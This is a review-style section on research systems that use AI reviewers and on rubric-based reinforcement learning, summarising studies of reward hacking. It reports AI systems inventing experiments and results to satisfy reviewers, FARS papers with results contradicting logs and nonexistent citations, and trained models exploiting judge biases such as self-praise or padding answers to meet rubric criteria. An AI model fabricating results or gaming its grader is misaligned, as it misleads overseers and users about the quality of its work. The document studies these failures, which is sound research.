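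Benchmarks can provide evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that starts from a published paper and tries to beat its results. An AI reviewer criticises the draft, a second agent runs experiments in response, and a third can send the project back to change the idea, which AppliedScientist cannot do. The system beat the published results for 86 of 107 papers, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%.

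Those results are better evidence of progress than the review scores, but selection affects them too. ScientistTwo tries many ideas, adjusts the promising ones and keeps the best, so some winners may lead partly because of chance or tuning on the benchmark. One paper received 8.0 from ScholarPeer, the reviewer that guided the revisions, and 6.5 from the Stanford reviewer. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from optimisation, because this is only one paper and the two reviewers are calibrated differently.

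### When the reviewer drops a criticism

A revision can make a criticism disappear from the next review without fixing the problem. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined this by simulating repeated submission. A language model revised low-scoring papers in response to AI reviews, and AI reviewers then scored them again, for up to six rounds of review. Like the editing loop that Hatzel and colleagues studied, the system did not run new experiments.

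In the version of the study with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers, one revision raised the average score of human-written papers by 0.26 to 0.30 points. The researchers selected papers that scored below 6 with all three models, so regression to the mean probably explains some of the gain.

They then compared 22 original papers with their revisions. GPT-5 identified 230 criticisms that appeared in reviews of the original but not in reviews of the revision. Of these, 56 required something that rewriting could not supply, such as a new baseline. Human annotators judged that the revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174, or 47%. If the 56 count as unaddressed, almost two-thirds of the 230 criticisms disappeared without a fix.

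Some of the criticisms would have disappeared anyway, because an AI reviewer doesn't list the same weaknesses every time it reads a paper. The study didn't have the unchanged originals reviewed a second time, so we don't know how many. Even so, the disappearance of a criticism is poor evidence that the problem was solved. If AppliedScientist's developers counted a weakness as resolved when their reviewer stopped raising it, the number actually resolved could be well below 128, although their system could at least run the missing experiments.

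Revision did little to raise the scores of papers about the failures of AI models, such as bias audits and studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). After five revisions, the average score for these papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75 with GPT-5.5 and from 5.60 to 5.15 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and barely changed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lack of progress is partly a selection effect, because the researchers noticed these papers when their scores stayed low.

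In a more convincing comparison, Li, Gu and colleagues paired papers about failures with papers about new methods that had the same human scores. The AI reviewers scored the papers about failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. A research system that chose its own topics could therefore gain more by not studying failures than these papers gained from a round of revision.

The automated reviewers may also favour text that sounds like a language model. The average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model polished 40% of the text. All three reviewers scored AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human-written papers on matched topics. When people judged the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI paper, they chose the human paper in 57% of judgments and the AI paper in 33%. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also selects for the reviewers' largest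 errors, so the disagreement would probably be smaller in a random sample.

A system can also satisfy a request for an experiment by making one up. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a case from their own system, which extends published papers. When an AI reviewer asked for ablations, the writing agent invented them, and the review score rose. The reviewer read only the paper, so it could not check the ablations against experimental records.

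Fabrication is not inevitable, though. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which the researchers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The agents started with more marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. Agents working on parts of the project misreported or invented results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case. It had specific instructions to double-check their work, which may explain the lack of fabrication in the final papers better than any general honesty among the agents.

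### When people compare the drafts

Automated judges can disagree sharply about one aspect of a revision while agreeing about another. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, had two paper-writing systems draft 40 papers each and revise them once under different AI reviewers. For one combination of writer and reviewer, Claude Fable 5 preferred the organisation and writing of the revised literature review in 72.5% of pairs and never preferred the original. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the original in 67.5% and the revision in 10%. Both judges usually judged the revised papers to have more scientific depth.

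Three people also compared revisions of six papers and preferred those guided by the researchers' own automated reviewer. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.087, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This measure can be low when most votes go the same way, but with only six papers, the human comparison adds little evidence.

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger human evidence. In its system, one language model proposes rubric criteria, another scores papers on them, and a regression uses the scores to predict each paper's first-year citations. The system repeatedly changes the criteria and keeps the most accurate set, which predicted citations better than human review scores did. A rewriter then edits a paper's text, but not its tables, for up to 120 steps, building on the version with the highest rubric score.

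Zhao and colleagues asked machine learning researchers and engineers, all with a relevant PhD or working towards one, to compare original and revised papers without knowing which was which. Three people judged each of 364 pairs. The majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%), and revisions received about 74% of individual votes.

This is the blind comparison that the five rewriting experiments lacked, and it shows that optimising an automated score can produce papers that people prefer. Whether the citation rubric was responsible is still unclear. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from the rewriter's instructions, the gain in predicted impact for borderline papers fell from 3.33 to 1.24 points. But people never compared papers revised with and without the rubric, so they might have liked papers with ordinary polishing just as much. They were also choosing the better paper overall,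 not checking whether each claim still matched its evidence.

The study also does not show that the revisions would attract more citations. The rubric was derived from differences between papers, so it may reflect popular topics or ambitious projects, which editing cannot add. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that Goodhart's law applies to citation counts.

Human scores also rose in Wang, Wang and colleagues' *ARISE* (2025), a system that writes survey papers, which summarise the research on a topic. Three language models score each draft out of 100, using 20 criteria. ARISE revises the draft until their average score reaches a target (92 in the published example). Average scores rose from 86.5 to 92.5.

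Stopping at a target inflates the final score much as picking the best draft does, because a lucky score ends the process and an unlucky one leads to another attempt. The target also gave ARISE an advantage over human-written surveys, which the same models scored at 86.2, because the human authors had not revised their work to satisfy this rubric.

Two professors, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student scored five of the surveys before and after revision. The average human score rose from 70.2 to 83.7, and every survey gained more than 10 points. Human scores rose more than twice as much as automated scores, whereas overoptimisation would normally make the automated scores rise faster. The automated scores had less room to rise, but that can't explain the size of the human gain.

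However, the experts used the same rubric that the system had optimised for. It gives points for summaries, visuals and formatting, so a survey that adds them will score higher whether a person or a model applies the rubric. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't mention blinding, so the experts may have known which version was the revision. The researchers also write in their limitations section that they were unable to involve human reviewers, which contradicts the expert study. A blind comparison by experts who had never seen the rubric would show whether the surveys had improved in ways that the rubric doesn't measure.

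## Training language models directly against a rubric score

Most revision systems leave the language model unchanged and use the score to improve one paper at a time. Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains the model so that its first attempt scores well. Researchers have measured the effects most closely on medical and scientific questions, whose answers are short enough for a judge to score about a million in one training run.

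### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models in five steps:

1. A strong language model reads a prompt and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
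4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight. The result, between 0 and 1, is the reward.
5. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose the prompt is "My baby has a fever" and the model writes four answers. The criteria below are invented, but their weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important, optional and pitfall criteria.

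| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when a fever needs emergency care (essential) | 1.0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature (important) | 0.7 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mentions fluids (optional) | 0.3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin (pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

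Answer A earns (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's average reward (0.66) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.24). This gives 0 for A and B, −1.4 for C and +1.4 for D, so the update makes D more likely and C less likely, while A and B contribute nothing to it. A and B earn the same reward, although B omits when the baby needs emergency care.

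Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, which limits how far the model drifts from its starting version in pursuit of reward.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Models trained on these ratings did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, they scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded that test. The 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is smaller but more convincing because the questions have known answers.

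### Judges that give undeserved credit

A rising reward can mislead because the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., May 2026) separated these two failures.

To measure judge error, they varied the judge but not the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of prompts (medical or scientific) and judge (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to mark answers from successive stages of training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

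With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the judge's own reward kept rising. The model ended up better by the panel's standard than it started, but the later part of training raised only the proxy score.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. The share rose by a similar amount in medicine when they trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters under the weak judge.

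The rise is better evidence of gaming than the level. A verdict that has just switched from "not met" to "met" is more likely than most to be a marking error, so some of these credits would be wrong even if the model had not learned to game the judge. The panel may also have rejected some correct credits in the strong-judge runs, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong training judge matched human experts about as well as the panel's members did.

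The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three groups:

- The answer met only part of a criterion (36%), for example by explaining two items when the criterion required three.
- The judge treated something implied or missing, such as the reason for a recommendation, as if the answer had stated it (35%).
- The judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of a specific claim (29%).

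The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better judge of this kind reduces the opportunities for gaming but doesn't eliminate any type of gaming.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, whereas the weak judge's reward gave no sign that training should stop.

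Using a better judge helped more than stopping training at the right time. The medical run trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, and ended at 27.7%, so stopping at the peak would have kept 1.6 points. The run trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and kept nearly all of its gain.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose model of a judge's score separates quality from bias, addressed both problems by introducing one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer normally, and its score served as the reference for quality. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature.

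The bonus rewarded particular words, polite closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset for following instructions. The model gamed the bonus in six of the eight runs:

| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
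| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers. Features with high ratios tended to start raising the score sooner, probably because training for quality also made them more frequent. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a model will quickly find a bias towards something good authors often do.

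Performance fell most in the self-praising models. On HealthBench, training with the clean judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, the clean judge raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, and the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find when gaming began from training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers to identify a likely exploit, counted how often it occurred, and searched for the step at which it became established. Running on Qwen3.5-plus, the agent was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, compared with 33 for a general coding agent on the same model. Simpler monitors that examined sampled steps separately missed three of the six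 cases.

Most of the agent's error came from the fixed-format run, where its estimate of when gaming began was 82 steps late. Gaming emerged gradually in that run, and the estimate was still within the range of plausible starting points. The agent's explanations were less reliable than its timing. In one run, it estimated the start of gaming to within five steps but labelled the problem as length inflation, when the planted bias favoured particular words.

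All six runs in this comparison contained gaming, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The planted biases also left obvious traces, such as repeated uses of "empower" or answers ending with "feel free to ask". A bias towards overstated novelty in research papers would be harder to spot by counting words.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues measured what a rubric leaves out by having the same panel of judges compare answers with and without it. The answers came from the untrained model and the final medical model trained under the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

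The panel's average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for content an answer should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that the imbalance in weight caused the decline.

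The 78.4% figure also depends on how the judges were told to compare answers. Judges working without a rubric were told to rate conciseness separately and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They rated factual correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer could score worse with the same error rate. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalise what the rubrics had encouraged. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by only about a quarter of a point.

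Errors by the judge and omissions from the rubric can also add to each other. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points after training with the strong one.

### Why adding up criteria can reward worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), a study of medical consultation, attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. A model that can't reliably give the right emergency advice can make up the lost reward by meeting easier criteria, as answer B did in the fever example.

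The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics with a weighted sum, using three random seeds. They measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each case. They measured appropriateness with separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The size of the fall depends on the judge. It was 8 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge and 19 points with GPT-5.6 Luna. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, also lost more than half its appropriateness score.

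The researchers saw the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. A paraphrase that preserved the meaning changed the reward by about as much as that deletion. A model could therefore omit its most important advice, name one more relevant item and still earn a higher reward.

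Their remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a model gives clear emergency advice in 10% of its answers and mentions fluids in 50%, independently, and each criterion has a weight of 1. In a weighted sum, raising either rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected total. If the two criteria form one group with a weight of 2, the expected total is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. Raising emergency advice to 20% then adds 0.1, but raising mentions of fluids to 60% adds only 0.02.

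ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which denies credit for faults such as delaying urgent care. The researchers tested it against other changes to the reward:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
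| Weighted sum, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 |
| ProRubric, strong drift penalty | 28.4 | 53.6 |

Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Changing the weights or shortening the answers recovered almost none of it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also distinguishes weighting criteria from choosing how to combine them.

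The strict all-or-nothing rule may not be necessary, though. A single rating for the whole checklist worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit within each group. In these versions, the judge no longer scores every criterion separately for a program to add up.

The results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Adding one criterion that required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user recovered 8.2 points even with the weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers left this criterion out of ProRubric because it is so close to what their test measures, but that closeness also makes it a good example of how much omitting a criterion can hurt performance.

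No version fully restored appropriateness while keeping most of the gain in coverage. ProRubric still adds its group scores together, so extra material can still raise the total, and its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The strong drift penalty nearly restored appropriateness but left a coverage gain of only 1.8 points. The lack of a drift penalty in the main runs doesn't explain the collapse in appropriateness, because the weighted sum still produced an appropriateness score of 27.9 with a mild penalty.

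Stopping early would not have helped much either. In repeated weighted-sum runs with more checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing defects in the rubric before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out random criteria at each step.

### Training that improved the reference judgment too

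The experiment closest to research papers had a better outcome. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans using the rubrics, which the model in training couldn't see.

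Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments, and its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They also thought its plans were sounder and more likely to lead to good results. But they judged the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of judgments and clearer to execute in 44%.

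Goel and colleagues had taken several precautions. They limited plans to 750 words because early versions had grown much longer. An item earned credit only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines on matters such as overlooked flaws and cost. As with ProRubric's grouping, addressing the item was not enough by itself. The grader also had to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it, which made it stricter and brought its marks closer to those of stronger judges.

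They also stopped at step 100. After about step 120, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4's scores began to diverge from them, and the plans gained unnecessary details. The experts saw only the plans from step 100, so their verdict doesn't show whether people would have noticed a decline.

Other results show that training on a rubric can improve the work. In the September study, training on the weighted sum raised the appropriateness of creative and practical writing by 16 points on a general four-criterion test, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. Training on science rubrics raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 42.9% to 49.8%.

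Using rubric scores to select training answers, a milder form of optimisation, improved medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate answers from an existing dataset, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and coverage by about nine points. This suggests that the rubrics can identify good answers when optimisation is mild, though the dataset's answers may have been better than Qwen3-4B's own regardless of the selection. The same training lowered the larger model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

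### How much of this applies to research papers

These experiments can answer some questions left open by studies of paper reviewing. Their checkpoints show when a proxy score starts to diverge from a reference judgment, as the 2022 overoptimisation curves did for simpler rewards. AppliedScientist's five rounds are too few and too noisy to show where this happens. Training with different judges on the same rubrics also shows how much the choice of judge affects the results, which is hard to learn from a system that changes its reviewer, prompts and experiments together.

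ProRubric beat the weighted sum on medical appropriateness with all three seeds, by 7.7 to 15.5 points. On GPQA-Diamond, it trailed by 3.5 and 5.6 points with two seeds and led by 6.6 with the third, so a comparison using one seed could have favoured either method. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of model, judge and subject only once, so their exact peaks and percentages are less certain than their main contrast between weak and strong judges.

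The warning about weighted sums applies most directly to automated paper reviewers that add up separate ratings, such as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. A reviewer that gives one overall rating is closer to the whole-checklist version, which did better in medicine, but it can still have the biases that Wang and colleagues planted.

The size of the damage may differ for research papers. They are much longer than the medical answers, which ran to a few thousand characters. Their readers also often want completeness, whereas a reader with an emergency needs the main advice quickly. In the September study, the weighted sum slightly outperformed ProRubric on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly answers that rewards broad coverage. But a model that writes papers can invent an experiment to satisfy a criterion, and none of these studies tested that.

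Most of the reference judgments also came from language models. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained with the weighted sum in 99% of the pairs for which it gave a consistent verdict, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of its consistent verdicts. Only Goel and colleagues asked human experts to compare work from before and after training, and those experts judged plans for research that had not yet been done.

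## Human panels' verdicts on machine-written papers

AppliedScientist's developers did not have people rescore the papers it revised, but people elsewhere have scored more than 200 complete papers written wholly or largely by machines. Automated reviewers also scored many of these papers, sometimes far above or below the human ratings.

### FARS: 166 papers from one continuous run

FARS (Fully Automated Research System) is a set of language-model agents built by the company Analemma. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's first public run, which lasted 417 hours and cost about $186,000. Starting from nine suggested topics in AI, the system chose hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote 166 papers without human help. Analemma published all of them, including weak papers and negative results, so they show the system's typical output better than a selection of successes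 would.

The company recruited reviewers through an open call on social media. It selected 88 of 583 applicants, mostly PhD students and all with reviewing experience, and 55 of them submitted reviews. They chose papers in their own fields and wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. They rated the papers on ICLR's 2026 scale and could inspect the code, logs and raw results behind each one.

| Overall rating | Share of reviews |
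|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 31.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% |
| 8 or 10 | none |

The papers' mean rating was 3.17, and no rating was above 6, the lowest rating that favours acceptance. On the criteria scored from 1 to 4, presentation averaged 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. Contribution, the lowest-scoring criterion, also had the strongest correlation with the overall rating (0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation). Reviewers criticised the experiments in 93% of reviews, often for using too few datasets.

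Sixteen papers (11.4%) had an average rating of 6. No reviewer gave more than 6, so every reviewer of these papers must have given a 6. Fourteen of the 16 had only one reviewer, and the other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviews.

The reviewers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. The gap between a paper's highest and lowest ratings averaged 2.0 points, compared with about 2.35 if the reviewers had drawn their ratings at random from the distribution in the table. This implies a correlation of very roughly 0.3 between two reviewers' ratings, similar to the figures for ICLR. The mean rating across all papers is therefore much more reliable than the verdict on any one paper.

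Reviewers also flagged integrity problems in 16.7% of reviews, covering 39 of the 140 papers. These included methods that the code did not implement, results that contradicted the logs, and citations to papers that do not exist. Reviewers flagged problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 and 2% of those that gave a 6. Part of this difference arises because reviewers who discover invented results will usually lower the rating.

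The panel has several weaknesses. The reviewers were volunteers, and the published list of their names includes two of the FARS paper's authors. Analemma also adapted ICLR's review form, telling reviewers not to penalise short papers and to treat a well-tested negative result as a full contribution. These instructions probably raised ratings, while the check against the code probably lowered some. Reviewers disclosed using a language model in 74.5% of reviews, mostly to polish or summarise text. A summary written by a model can influence what a reviewer notices, even if the ratings are the reviewer's own.

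### The Stanford reviewer's average of 5.00

Tang and colleagues also had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer score 165 of the papers. It gave them an average of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from people when each paper counts equally. Some accounts of FARS instead report a Stanford average of 5.05 and compare it with 4.21, the average human reviewers gave ICLR submissions. This comparison seems to put FARS above the typical human author.

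The comparison mixes two scales. Jiang and Ng fitted the Stanford reviewer's score to human ratings from ICLR 2025. The 4.21 appears to be an average on the 2026 scale, where every rating below the acceptance threshold is one point lower than in 2025. The change of scale could therefore explain most of the apparent 0.84-point lead.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using the Stanford reviewer to score both 102 FARS papers and 200 human-written submissions to ICLR 2025. The FARS papers averaged 5.06, the rejected human papers 5.34 and the accepted ones 5.59. The 0.28-point gap between the FARS papers and the rejected human papers is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

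Human reviewers also rated FARS lower than ICLR submissions, with averages of about 3.2 and 4.21. The scale was apparently the same, but the reviewers and instructions were different.

### How much of the gap comes from machine authorship

The Stanford average for FARS is about 1.8 points above the human average, and part of this gap also comes from the change of scale. Converting the FARS reviewers' ratings of 0, 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 5 raises the human average from 3.17 to 3.99 and reduces the gap to about one point.

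Much of the rest could come from the Stanford reviewer's tendency to score papers too close to the middle, which also affects human-written papers. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, average human ratings of accepted and rejected papers differed by 1.52 points, but average Stanford scores differed by only 0.25. A straight line through these two pairs of averages predicts a Stanford score of about 5.2 for a human-written paper that people rate 4.0. FARS papers scored slightly lower.

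However, papers from older research systems don't fit this explanation:

| Papers | Stanford reviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | 6.54 |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | 5.02 |
| FARS | 5.00 | 3.23 (about 4.0 on the 2025 scale) |
| CycleResearcher | 2.78 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist, 2024 version | 2.29 | 3.6 |

The Stanford scores for the last two systems come from Tang and colleagues, and the human scores from Weng and colleagues. The Stanford reviewer scored these systems' papers well below the human averages, which suggests that it does not simply score everything around 5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores cover different selections of papers and Weng and colleagues used only three experts. Even so, no single correction would fit both FARS and the older systems, since subtracting a point from every Stanford score would bring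 FARS closer to its human average but move the other two further from theirs.

When only human ratings are compared, FARS has no clear lead over other systems. Tang and colleagues find it reassuring that FARS's human ratings exceed the automated scores of most earlier systems, but this again compares people's ratings of one group of papers with a model's scores for another.

The Stanford reviewer was more lenient on FARS than the human reviewers by average score, but not by the share of high scores. It gave only 1.8% of the papers a 6 or more, while 11.4% had a human average of at least 6. Most of that difference comes from papers with a single human reviewer. Among papers with two or three human reviewers, 2.1% averaged at least 6, almost the same share as under the Stanford reviewer.

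These results are not evidence of gaming, because the pipeline did not select or revise papers to raise the Stanford score. Analemma designed FARS to test focused hypotheses rather than to produce polished conference papers, and used the Stanford reviewer to compare finished papers from several systems. A language-model agent approved the research proposals, however, so FARS may favour some of the same features as the Stanford reviewer. The gap shows that a score can be badly calibrated for a new kind of paper before anyone starts optimising it.

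### Agents4Science 2025

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an online conference for papers with an AI system as first author, which researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held in October 2025. People could be co-authors, and only 23% of the submissions were reported as at least 95% AI work at every stage, from the hypothesis to the writing. The conference therefore tested reviewers mostly on collaborations between people and AI.

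Three models reviewed each of the 253 complete submissions, using the same prompt and the NeurIPS scale from 1 to 6. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between pairs of models' scores averaged 0.48.

The organisers had tuned the prompt on papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025 to increase the correlation between the models' scores and average human scores. Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so the tuning gave them no reason to prefer a prompt that made the three models score at the same level. The spread therefore doesn't show that AI-written papers were especially hard for the models to score. A later version of Gemini was also about two points more generous than its competitors on human-written ICLR papers, though on a longer scale.

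Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 across the three models was reviewed by one human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The average gap between a model's score and the expert's was 0.91 points for GPT-5, 1.09 for Claude and 2.73 for Gemini. Since the scale stops at 6, Gemini's gap implies that the experts' average was probably no higher than about 3.3, well below the 4.0 cutoff for the first stage. Some of this drop is expected when papers are selected on a noisy score.

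Experts saw only papers that had already scored well. GPT-5's small gap therefore doesn't prove that its scores were right for the other 174 submissions, and the conference results don't show whether the models wrongly rejected any of them.

The experts' comments explain some of the disagreement. Gemini called one paper on human-like text generation "technically flawless", but the human reviewer wrote that its experiments looked either unfinished or selectively reported. Human reviewers also found some papers technically correct but uncreative. They liked others. For example, an economics professor said a job market simulation was well supported by its results.

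The AI reviewers did find real faults. In one paper, all three noticed that the abstract didn't match the content, and in another, a model found two different values for the same statistic. Such errors are visible in the manuscript. To look for invented sources, the organisers built a separate tool that searched the web for every reference. It flagged at least one reference in 56% of the submissions, although a failed search doesn't prove that a source is fake.

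The organisers used both human and AI reviews to choose 48 papers. Papers with almost no human contribution made up 23% of the submissions but 15% of the papers chosen. Human involvement may have improved the papers, but the difference does not reflect human judgement alone, because AI reviewers helped make the selection.

### The AI Scientist's workshop submissions

The AI Scientist's developers submitted three of its papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and the limits of deep learning. The workshop's organisers and ICLR's leadership had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. This is the only blind test described here in which people reviewed human and machine papers together.

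Yamada and colleagues report that they selected the most promising outputs at each stage, from ideas to finished manuscripts. In choosing the final three papers, they considered whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. They did not edit the papers. They point out that without this filtering the system would still have written the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is a fair argument about what the system can produce, but the result is weak evidence about the quality of its typical paper.

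One paper received ratings of 6, 7 and 6. It ranked in the top 45% of the workshop's submissions, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the first account of the experiment, says the paper studied a technique for making a neural network's internal representations change smoothly over a sequence. The paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

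The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while ICLR's main conference accepted 32%. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, the probability of one or none being accepted would be about 22%. One acceptance out of three is therefore compatible with the papers being of average quality for the workshop, or weaker. The team itself judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

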